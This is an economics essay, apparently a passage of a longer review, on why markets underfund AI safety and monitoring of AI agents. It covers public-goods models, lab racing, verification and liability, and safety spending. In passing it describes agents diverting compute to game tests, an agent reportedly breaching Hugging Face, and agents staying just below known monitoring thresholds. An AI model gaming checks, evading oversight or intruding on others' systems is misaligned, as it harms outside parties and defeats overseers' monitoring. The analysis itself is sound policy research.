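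Suppose, for example, that one foundation has a budget of $100 million and another has $80 million. Each wants a shared safety fund to equal half the sum of its own budget and the other's contribution. They give $40 million and $20 million, so the fund has $60 million. If $10 million is then moved from the richer foundation's budget to the poorer one's, each has $90 million and gives $30 million, and the fund still has $60 million. Each foundation also has $60 million left for its other work, as before.

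A larger transfer does increase the fund. If $50 million moves instead, the first foundation stops giving and the second gives $65 million.

The same logic limits how much a government can increase the fund by adding to it. If it taxes each foundation $10 million and puts the $20 million into safety, the foundations cut their gifts by $10 million each, and the total stays at $60 million. Economists call this crowding out. If the $20 million comes instead from taxpayers who were giving nothing, the fund grows, but only by about $6.7 million.

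In the contribution model, crowding out is even stronger, because the amount a stakeholder wants to spend does not depend on its wealth. If a government spends $3 billion, the holder of the 20 percent share cuts its own spending to $1.6 billion and the risk stays the same, no matter who paid the tax. Public spending would make people safer only if it exceeded $4.6 billion. Where fifty or more small stakeholders were spending nothing, there is no private spending to crowd out, so every public dollar adds to safety spending. Public money therefore does the most good in safety work that private parties neglect entirely.

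Changing the price of contributing works better than changing incomes. Faias and colleagues describe Varian's later result that two contributors can both gain by subsidising each other's contributions. In the example, a subsidy of 80 cents on the dollar would lead the holder of the 20 percent share to buy the full $7.8 billion of safety. However, someone has to pay the subsidy, and arranging that also requires collective action.

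### Why altruism helps less than it seems

People do care about strangers. Suppose someone whose own share of the loss is negligible counts other people's losses at 10 percent of their full value. By the formula, this person wants total safety spending of $3.2 billion, the same as a stakeholder who bears a tenth of the loss. A weight of 2 percent or less leads to no spending.

Altruism of this kind raises the target, but adding more altruists doesn't raise it further. A million people with the same 10 percent weight all want a total of $3.2 billion spent, and they all stop contributing when spending reaches that level. Altruists can free ride on each other because they want safety for everyone, and someone else's dollar buys it as well as their own.

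*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that if people give to charity purely for such reasons, the fraction who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows. Faias and colleagues add that only the richest contribute in the large-economy version of the model. But surveys of the period found that more than 85 percent of American households gave to charity, so Andreoni concluded that a realistic theory had to include other motives.

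Those motives include social pressure, guilt, sympathy and a "warm glow" from the act of giving. Andreoni (1990) formally modelled this warm glow in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*. A donor who wants to have done their part doesn't get that satisfaction from someone else's donation, and may keep giving after the total reaches a target. This kind of giving can grow with the population, so the prediction that a large group will contribute nothing is too strong.

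People may still give too little, because the glow comes from giving, whether or not the total matches the size of the danger. Suppose 50 million people give $20 each, or $1 billion in all. If nobody else was paying, the probability of catastrophe falls from 1 percent to 0.61 percent and the expected loss falls by $39 billion, an excellent return. But if the holder of the 20 percent share was already spending $4.6 billion, it can cut its own budget by $1 billion, in which case the donations only replace money it would have spent.

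### Total, best and weakest effort

So far every dollar has counted equally, whoever spent it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) also considers cases where only the largest or only the smallest individual contribution determines how much the community gets. Underprovision is worse when only the largest counts and considerably milder when only the smallest does.

Total effort describes monitoring coverage reasonably well, because each additional AI agent checked removes a little risk, no matter who checks it. Varian's version of this case differs from the contribution model only in that each new party brings its own loss instead of taking a share of a fixed one. As the group grows, total effort therefore stays the same while the ideal amount rises, whereas in the contribution model total effort falls.

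The order of decisions also matters. Varian proves that deciding in turn, rather than at the same time, never increases total effort and sometimes reduces it. For example, if a party with a 20 percent share and another with a 15 percent share decide at the same time, the larger pays $4.6 billion. If the larger can first commit to paying nothing, the smaller pays $4.0 billion, and the larger is better off although the world is less safe.

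The best-effort case fits a research breakthrough that everyone can copy, since ten laboratories that each do a tenth of the work may discover nothing. In the example with ten equal stakeholders, one funds a $3.2 billion project and the other nine wait. The funder bears $5.2 billion, including its $2 billion share of the remaining expected loss, while each of the others bears only $2 billion. Each stakeholder would therefore prefer that another fund the project.

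Suppose each stakeholder decides independently whether to fund the whole project or nothing, and all follow the same strategy. In equilibrium, each funds it with a probability of about 10 percent. There is then a 36 percent chance that nobody funds it and a 25 percent chance that two or more fund it and duplicate the work. Limited budgets make the problem worse. If no stakeholder can raise more than $1 billion, the best project any of them can fund alone is a $1 billion one, although together they could afford far more. Duplication is less wasteful in real research to the extent that separate teams try different ideas, since a second attempt may succeed where the first fails.

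Weakest effort describes restraint that one holdout can undo. Suppose ten developers with equal stakes each give up some revenue by delaying a release, and only the smallest sacrifice counts. If nine of them give up $3.2 billion each, the tenth will too, because giving up less would reduce everyone's protection, including its own, so none can free ride. They would also choose $3.2 billion each if they decided jointly, and Varian shows that this match holds for identical parties in general. Protection is more expensive in this case because all ten must give up an amount that only one would need to give up if efforts added together, and the best attainable risk is 0.2 percent instead of 0.02 percent.

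Developers may fail to make the full sacrifice because they don't trust each other to do the same. If one developer is expected to give up nothing, the others' sacrifices are wasted, so it is also an equilibrium for all ten developers to do nothing, or for all of them to make the same partial sacrifice. It helps if developers act in turn and can see each other's choices, because the first can then make the full sacrifice knowing that the others will match it. A pledge that binds only if the others pledge too serves a similar purpose.

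Neither remedy works on a developer with little to lose. If nine developers each bear 10 percent of the loss and the tenth bears only 1 percent, the tenth prefers to make no sacrifice, and the other nine then have no reason to make any. Uncertainty is also a problem, because even the best equilibrium is inefficient when the parties do not know each other's costs, as Barbieri and Malueg find in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*.

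Laboratory games support the ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had participants contribute in sequence and found the least free riding when the weakest effort determined the outcome and the most when the best effort did. They also remark that people free ride far less in practice than the traditional theory predicts. Hirshleifer had earlier used the weakest-effort case to explain why people are unusually unselfish in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their duty and so nobody can leave it to others.

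### Restraint among rivals

Restraint by AI developers probably falls between total effort, where safety depends on everyone's combined restraint, and weakest effort, where it depends on the least restrained developer. One company's caution removes the danger from its own systems but not from its rivals'. The cautious company also loses its position in the market, a loss that the contribution model leaves out.

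*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both effects. In the model, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the business of all three, and a laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win commercial leadership.

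Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, before a laboratory will accept the delay. Under a common rule for all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, because that just offsets the cost of waiting for profits. A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so free riding raises the requirement to 0.75 points, and the contest for leadership raises it to 8.3 points.

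In this scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent when the laboratories race and 6 percent under the common rule. It is 12 percent with free riding alone and 33 percent with the contest alone. The two forces amplify each other because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger responds more strongly to any reward for speed. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at an assumed speed. The figures therefore illustrate how the forces interact and are not predictions of the risk.

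Gan also finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than the same restraint by all, and that adding laboratories makes each of them race harder. A shareholder who owned equal parts of all three would not care which one won, so diversified ownership could in principle end the race, but only if such shareholders controlled the laboratories and used their control to end it.

Self-interest alone can sometimes produce restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can observe each other's progress and adjust their speed at any time, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm does better to pause until safety catches up. When the risk is low, the firms race, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder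 to sustain, since a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

How high the risk must be before firms gain by slowing down depends on how much they profit from racing. Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that racing forever is more profitable for each firm than keeping pace with safety unless the chance of disaster exceeds roughly 10 percent a year. At 5 percent a year, even two firms that trusted each other completely would earn more by racing, because they count only their own lost profits and not the losses to everyone else.

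## Why the market buys too little monitoring of AI agents

A firm that slows down to reduce a shared danger gives up revenue and gets little in return. Monitoring usually benefits the firm more, because an agent that misuses its computing time wastes its owner's money, and the owner can recover some of that money by checking on the agent. How much monitoring the market leaves undone depends on how much of the damage from agents falls on people other than their owners.

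### Who paid for the Hugging Face breach

When an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it first harmed a company that had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' full execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what they did. By July 27, OpenAI had agreed to neither. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), the chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose to press these requests instead of going to court. The breach may have cost Hugging Face more or less than the $100 million it requested.

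The consequences for OpenAI came later. In late August it published its findings and its plans for better security and monitoring in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI faced inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and individual attorneys general in four states. These consequences give OpenAI a reason to watch its agents more closely, but they came only after the harm, and only because everyone knew whose agent was responsible.

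Nguyen and colleagues warn that people investigating a "rogue" agent's behaviour can overlook management's decisions and so help build the company's defence. One of those decisions is how closely to monitor the agent, and economic models can show what a profit-seeking firm would choose.

### How an agent divides its capacity

Pinter, of the Bank for International Settlements, considers an economy of many identical firms. Each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as getting code through its tests without making it work. The owner cannot reverse this split and can only hire workers to go with the useful AI services that remain.

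After production, a common event may destroy part of everyone's output. Its probability is

q = 1 − exp(−ξ·X)

where X is total diversion across all firms and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. Pinter cites the Hugging Face breach as one reason to think that diversion at one firm can hurt others.

The agent's objective combines the firm's profit with a score from the unauthorised task. It chooses b to maximise

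m·Π(a) + ψ·ln(1 + b/b₀)

Here Π(a) is the firm's profit before any common loss, and m is the fraction it can expect to keep, given the possible loss. The weight ψ measures how strongly the agent is pulled towards the unauthorised task, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops adding to the score.

The agent stops diverting when the last unit of capacity is worth the same to it in both uses:

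m·Π′(a) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit the firm loses when the agent diverts one more unit, and the right side is the score the agent gains. If the left side is larger even when b is zero, the agent diverts nothing, so an agent can have a bad objective and never act on it.

The fraction m multiplies the profit but not the score. A coding agent gets credit for passing a test today, even if a disaster later wipes out the income from the software. If a disaster reduced the score in the same proportion as the profit, the disaster would not change the agent's choice.

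### Prices restrain agents and shared risk encourages them

When agents everywhere divert more, firms have fewer useful AI services for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining services more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to useful work. Pinter calls this price discipline.

In one of Pinter's examples, the formulas imply that if all agents divert half their capacity, output and wages fall by 13 percent and the last unit of useful services becomes 74 percent more valuable. Most of this increase comes from scarcity, which would raise the value by 59 percent even if wages stayed the same.

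When the share of tasks that need people drops from 65 to 55 percent in the model, diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 percent of capacity. Wages restrain agents less as AI replaces workers, but useful AI work is more valuable to begin with. The comparison holds total capacity fixed, and firms could undo the improvement by installing more AI in response.

The common risk works against price discipline. More diversion makes a common loss more likely, so firms can expect to keep less of their profit, and useful work becomes less attractive to the agent compared with its score. The example with the 13 percent fall in output assumes an extreme loss that would leave only 1 percent of output. If agents divert half their capacity, the chance of that loss is 92 percent. Even after the 74 percent rise, the last unit of useful work is worth 84 percent less to the agent than if nobody diverted anything.

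This feedback can lead the same agents and firms to two very different outcomes. In the good equilibrium, agents divert about 3 percent of capacity and the chance of a common loss is 14 percent. In the bad one, they divert about 87 percent, output before the loss is a third lower, and the loss is almost certain. Each outcome sustains itself because agents have a reason to do useful work if they expect little diversion, but not if they expect a disaster. A third equilibrium, at 35 percent, is unstable because a small error in expectations would lead away from it.

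The weight ψ is 0.023 in this example. If ψ rose by 18 percent, only the bad equilibrium would remain. If monitoring reduced it by a little more than a quarter, agents would divert nothing. No firm can achieve that alone, because its checks do not change the agents at other firms, which create nearly all the risk it faces.

A provider that controlled many firms' agents would have more influence over the common risk, but it would also take into account that diversion lowers the wages its clients pay. Pinter finds that putting more firms under one controller can raise or lower diversion, and raises it when the common risk is weak.

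### Three costs that investors leave out

When owners decide how much AI capacity to install, each allows for some diversion by its own agent but treats wages and the chance of a common loss as beyond its control. If all owners expand together, there are three gaps between what they expect and what society gets:

- The price gap arises because expansion raises wages. Useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more of the new capacity than owners expected.
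- The incentive gap arises because this diversion makes a common loss likelier, which weakens the agents' reason to do useful work and leads to still more diversion.
- The direct risk gap is the higher chance that everyone loses income.

Higher wages harm society only through the diversion they cause, since the extra pay itself is a transfer from owners to workers. If firms hire workers before the agents divide their capacity, the price gap disappears but the other two remain.

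In Pinter's numerical example, owners install one unit of capacity. At that point, the marginal cost of capacity is 0.200 and its marginal benefit to society is 0.141, both measured in human welfare. The best amount is about 0.86 units, so owners overinvest.

With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose a final product combines software with consumer devices. Installing more AI in the device industry increases the supply of devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Software agents then move some of their existing capacity back into useful work.

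In the example, software agents divert 61 percent of their capacity and device agents a quarter of 1 percent. An extra unit of software capacity raises total diversion across the economy by 0.634 units, while an extra unit of device capacity lowers it by 0.021. Society would gain from less AI in software and more in devices.

Pinter repeated the exercise with 27 combinations of reward weights. A small expansion in devices raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14. In the other 11, the gain from higher production outweighed the extra risk. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily replace one good with the other, because a shortage of software then raises its price too little.

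### When more verification helps

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for code that does not work. Verification lowers ψ, the agent's pull towards the unauthorised task. An owner whose agent is diverting capacity always buys some verification, because the first checks cost almost nothing and recover useful work.

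If diversion posed no common risk, society would be slightly better off if owners verified less. Each owner expects to hire workers at the current wage, but when all owners verify more, they all want more workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then pays less than owners expected, and agents divert more than they otherwise would.

When risk is shared, verification has two further benefits that owners ignore. It lowers the chance of disaster and gives agents everywhere a stronger incentive to do useful work. These benefits may or may not outweigh the wage effect. In Pinter's numerical example, there is a 4 percent chance of a common loss that would halve everyone's income. The formulas imply that more verification raises welfare in this case, but would lower it if diversion were less than about a quarter as dangerous as the example assumes.

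If all owners move a little money from AI capacity to verification, starting from the amounts they choose for themselves, welfare rises whenever some common risk exists. This holds as long as the risk feedback is not strong enough to make diversion unstable. The smaller stock of capacity leaves agents less to divert, and better verification keeps the amount of useful work about the same.

Suppose owners in the example buy 12 percent more verification and pay for it by installing 4.5 percent less capacity. Diversion falls by roughly 12 percent, useful work hardly changes, and the chance of a common loss drops from 4.3 to about 3.8 percent. An owner's last dollar already earns the same return in either use, so a small shift barely changes the owner's return, which is why owners don't make it on their own.

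In this model, firms buy too little monitoring for the amount of AI they run, even when more monitoring alone would not help. A subsidy for verification might not fix this, since firms could also change their capacity in response. Pinter notes that such a policy would need a separate calculation.

### How large the effect might be

To get a rough sense of scale, Pinter asked recent versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok for parameter values. Each model assessed an imaginary British economy with 10,000 identical software firms three times. The models estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a loss of at least 5 percent of output would be if agents diverted a tenth of their capacity, and how much income would survive such a loss.

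Each of the twelve central assessments leads to a single equilibrium with low diversion. Agents divert 1.0 to 6.6 percent of capacity, and the chance of a common loss over the year is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. The risk feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

Multiplying each chance by the size of the loss gives an expected common loss of 0.01 to 0.24 percent of annual income. In every case, diversion wastes at least nearly three times that much output inside firms. Firms would therefore have a direct interest in preventing much of the damage, although workers would bear part of it through lower wages.

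The language models also supplied 36 scenarios. In the two most severe, the chances of a common loss are 68 and 83 percent, and the expected common losses are 37 and 58 percent of income, roughly six to ten times the output wasted inside firms. So the argument that firms monitor too little depends mainly on disasters that are unlikely according to the central assessments.

These figures are guesses by language models about agents much like themselves, and nobody has measured the quantities involved. The low diversion is largely an input the models supplied, not a result derived from Pinter's equations. The models' answers also defined diversion differently. Some described an agent that manipulates its own firm's tests, and others an agent that interferes with systems many firms share.

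### Work that nobody checks

Owners in Pinter's model can always buy more verification, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from the worry that people able to check AI work are becoming scarce. In their basic formula, the cost of checking a task is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes for results to appear, divided by the checker's expertise. More computing power makes automating a task cheaper but does not make people check faster.

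A firm skips a check that costs more than the firm itself would gain from it. Suppose checking a piece of agent-written code costs $100 and would save the firm an expected $60 and outsiders an expected $200. The check is worth $260 in total, but the firm skips it. If the firm's own saving were $120, it would run the check, and outsiders would get $200 of protection for free. Some tasks cannot be checked at any price, because their failures take too long to appear or are too complex for anyone to recognise.

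Catalini and colleagues call the resulting unpriced risk a "Trojan Horse" externality, because faulty work looks like good work until the damage appears. They measure it as

(1 − τ)·(1 − v)·N

where N is the amount of work agents do, v is the share that people can verify, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the agents follow human intent. Suppose agents work a million hours, people verify 60 percent of the work and τ is 0.95. That leaves 20,000 hours of misaligned work that nobody has checked. If agents then do ten times as much work but people can only check the same number of hours, the figure rises to 470,000, more than twenty times as much.

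The formula probably overstates the externality, because it counts all unverified misaligned work, including work that harms only the firm that commissioned it. Pinter separates the firm's own loss from the common loss, which gives a better idea of what a firm will neglect.

Firms can save money by using AI to check AI, but an agent and its checker may share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes five errors in every 100 tasks. An independent checker that misses 10% of those errors would let through one in every 200 tasks, while a checker trained similarly to the agent that misses 80% would let through eight. A firm using either checker could truthfully report that it had checked every task.

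Good checking also requires a record of past failures, which is a public good if everyone can use it. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will keep these records private as a competitive advantage, so other firms will repeat the same mistakes. For example, the execution traces that Hugging Face requested were the records most useful for preventing another breach, and they belonged to the company whose agents had caused the first.

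Firms also have too little incentive to train people who can check AI agents' work. Entry-level work teaches people skills they could later use to supervise agents, often for another employer, so a firm that automates this work saves on wages without bearing the full loss of training.

### What a price on risk would have to measure

Firms benefit more from a check when they are liable for harm. In the $100 example, a firm that had to pay half of the outsiders' losses would gain $160 from checking, so it would check. Catalini and colleagues favour liability backed by insurance or capital requirements, but say private capital may be unable to insure the systemic effects of very advanced AI.

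Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper that Krier co-wrote, propose building incentives into the markets where AI agents trade with one another. They worry that rigorous checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so that less careful agents take its customers. Four of their proposals would put a price on safety or harm:

| Proposal | How it works | What someone has to measure |
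|---|---|---|
| Safety certificate | Agents that pass safety tests can charge more | Whether the agent stays safe under attack and in unfamiliar conditions |
| Risk-based premium | Insurance costs more for agents with riskier roles and tasks | How likely each role is to cause harm, and how much |
| Corrective charge | An agent pays for the costs it imposes on others | The cost to others of each action |
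| Forfeitable bond | An agent loses a deposit if it causes harm maliciously or negligently | Whether the agent was at fault |

A certificate earns a higher price only if buyers value what it certifies, and there is little evidence that customers will pay to protect strangers. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest making certification a condition of entry to the market, which would avoid relying on buyers' goodwill, but they acknowledge that the risks of a complex task can't always be estimated in advance. Insurers would have a similar problem setting premiums. They might also inspect the agents they cover, and they can learn from frequent accidents, but they have no claims history for a catastrophe that has never happened.

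The paper illustrates corrective charges with a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with repetitive text makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. The database could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95 percent redundant and a low fee for new, verifiable information. This is feasible because software can compare a new entry with the existing ones, but the fee would also discourage repetition that is useful. There is no comparable way to measure the chance that an agent will break into another company's computers.

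A direct charge on diversion would be even harder. If a tax authority could measure diversion cheaply, the owner probably could too, and would already be using the measurement to control the agent. Agents could also game any fixed measure. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below known thresholds, and recommend that overseers keep some of their triggers secret and change them over time.

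Installed capacity is easier to measure. In Pinter's two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity in software raises welfare, while the same charge in devices lowers it. Charging both raises welfare, and did so in all 27 variations. But the gain is small, equivalent to a 0.047 percent increase in consumption for a charge set at 10 percent of the average marginal cost of installing capacity. A capacity charge also treats careful and careless firms alike. It encourages verification only indirectly, by making it more attractive to recover wasted capacity than to install more.

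Governments can already roughly measure capacity by the electricity that data centres use. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to this electricity use. But electricity meters cannot separate AI from other computing, and companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes. Legislators also have to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the owner of the data centre should pay.

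Faivre and Cen point out that such a tax could also pay for the auditors and technical staff that regulators lack. Pinter's calculation returns all the revenue to households, so it leaves out this possible benefit. If public auditors published their findings, every firm could use them, including the records of failure that companies have reason to keep private.

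## How much is spent on safety and how much would be enough

If each party bears only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe, theory predicts that together they will spend too little to prevent it. Low spending alone would not confirm this prediction, because it could also mean that the danger is tiny or that money can do little to reduce it. Testing the prediction requires an estimate of how much spending would be best for everyone together.

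### What prevention is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates how much of its income society should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

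The right amount to spend also depends on how much danger the money removes. Jones writes the remaining risk as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·exp(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, x is the share of GDP spent each year, and α measures how quickly spending works. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years. Half of it is removable, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that. In other words, about $31 trillion would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

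Jones finds that the best choice in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. In January 2026, Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

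The percentages seem to rest on a mismatch of units, because the model treats spending as a share of ten years' income but counts the value of life in single years of income. In the baseline case, this makes prevention look ten times as cost-effective as the assumptions imply. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The model values an average adult's remaining life at the end of the decade at roughly 120 years' income, so the reduction is worth only about 0.4 years' income, a quarter of its cost.

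| Assumptions | Best spending according to Jones (percent of GDP a year) | Return on the first dollar with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | $0.42 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 | $0.21 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 | $0.85 |
| Only 20 percent of the risk is removable | 5.9 | $0.17 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 | $0.14 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 | $0.98 |
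| One future generation counts | 29.5 | $1.55 |

When the first dollar spent on safety returns less than a dollar, the best amount to spend is zero. With matching units, only about 15 percent of the simulations would justify any spending.

Safety spending may still be worthwhile. Jones had no data on its effectiveness, and a curve on which $31 trillion removes a quarter of the risk is a poor guide to the first few billion dollars, which can go to the most promising work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also has no measurements of what safety research achieves, but it assumes far greater benefits. In its scenario, AI speeds up AI research for 18 months and catastrophe has a 75 percent chance. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51 percent, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months'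 service. If the initial chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

A simpler test does not use the curve. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so another $1 billion of safety work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about three in ten million. In August 2025 Jones called spending $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". Over a decade that would cost $1 trillion, and it would have to remove 3 percent of a 1 percent risk to break even. Counting people in other countries would make the required reduction smaller.

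This is a low bar if the danger is anywhere near 1 percent and researchers have useful things to try. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is more doubtful in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Covid caused identifiable deaths and the cost of fighting it was well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari also compares AI to climate change, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP and whose probabilities are easier to predict.

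Lashkari also asks whether private decisions about AI safety are inefficient. Jones's model can't be used to answer this because one representative person decides for everybody, which rules out free riding.

### What developers and funders spend

It is hard to find out how much developers spend on safety. Epoch AI breaks down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety.

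Counts of people are easier to find. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical total includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Each organisation's figure is what the post calls an intuitive guess, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One reader put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40, and another suggested that the total might be 50 to 100 percent too low.

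At $300,000 each, these 1,100 people would cost $330 million a year, or $660 million if the true number were twice as high. That excludes computing, which could cost far more. Gan's scenario assumes that a developer uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and 50 percent for capability research. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development costs at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. If safety received one-eleventh of that, as Gan's shares would suggest, Anthropic alone would have spent almost $900 million on safety in six months.

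Public targets for safety spending are higher than the share Gan assumes. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then for alignment over four years. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

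Publications are another rough indicator of how much labs spend on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. But this method counts a short blog post as much as a year-long project, and Anthropic's share may have fallen only because it began to publish more about its products.

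Developers also contribute to shared funds. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it now has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, charities and several government bodies. The AI Safety Fund has over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of more than $5 million for 11 projects on subjects such as detecting scheming by AI agents and preventing biological attacks.

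These funds show that competitors can pay jointly for research, but the sums are small. The whole Alignment Project is worth less than Anthropic spent on an average day of research and development in early 2026. Lashkari puts AI investment in 2025 at about 1 percent of American GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year. Anthropic alone now plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026).

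Much more philanthropic money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the funder Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research. A further $40 billion a year for Coefficient Giving depends on two stock-market listings, and even a small part of that would transform safety research. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the main donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would also shrink safety budgets.

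### The record of voluntary measures

Bengio and colleagues count market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. If someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of another person without consent, for example, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm, not the developer. Bengio and colleagues say only that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the best level of protection, and they don't estimate how large it is.

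Companies have taken some precautions that the law does not require. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work in the long term. There is too little incident reporting and monitoring to show how much these measures reduce risk or how consistently companies apply them.

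The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and fails xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The industry scored lowest on existential safety, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This fits the free-rider argument, which predicts the largest gap where outsiders would receive most of the benefit. But only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk. The grades also reflect reviewers' judgments of the quality of each company's efforts and don't measure how far its spending falls short.

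### Other reasons for low spending

A shortage of good projects could also keep spending down. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. The AI Safety Fund chose its 11 projects from more than 100. Researchers want more money than these funds provide, but some rejected applications were surely weak, and it is unclear how many of the 41 rejected full proposals a larger fund would have supported. Even if money is not the immediate constraint, years of low funding may have left the field with too few experienced researchers to supervise new projects.

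Safety spending is probably low partly because people disagree about the danger. A company that sees almost no risk will spend little on preventing a catastrophe, even if it would bear every loss itself. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Critics quoted by Lashkari object that many of the questions reflected the viewpoint of people who were already worried.

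A much lower estimate of the danger does not necessarily remove the case for spending. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 would still expect American losses of $340 billion, and another $1 billion would be worth spending if it removed 0.3 percent of the danger. Disagreement about the danger also explains some companies' spending better than others'. Anthropic, for example, takes the danger seriously but blames a collective action problem for the limits of its commitments.

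Some safety work may be missing from the figures because companies treat it as product work. For example, engineers who stop a coding agent from faking test results may belong to a product team. The staff count covers teams that work on safety full time, and its author acknowledges that many other employees may contribute some of their time. Total safety spending could be much higher than the count suggests, but work that customers pay for probably does more to improve everyday reliability than to protect third parties.

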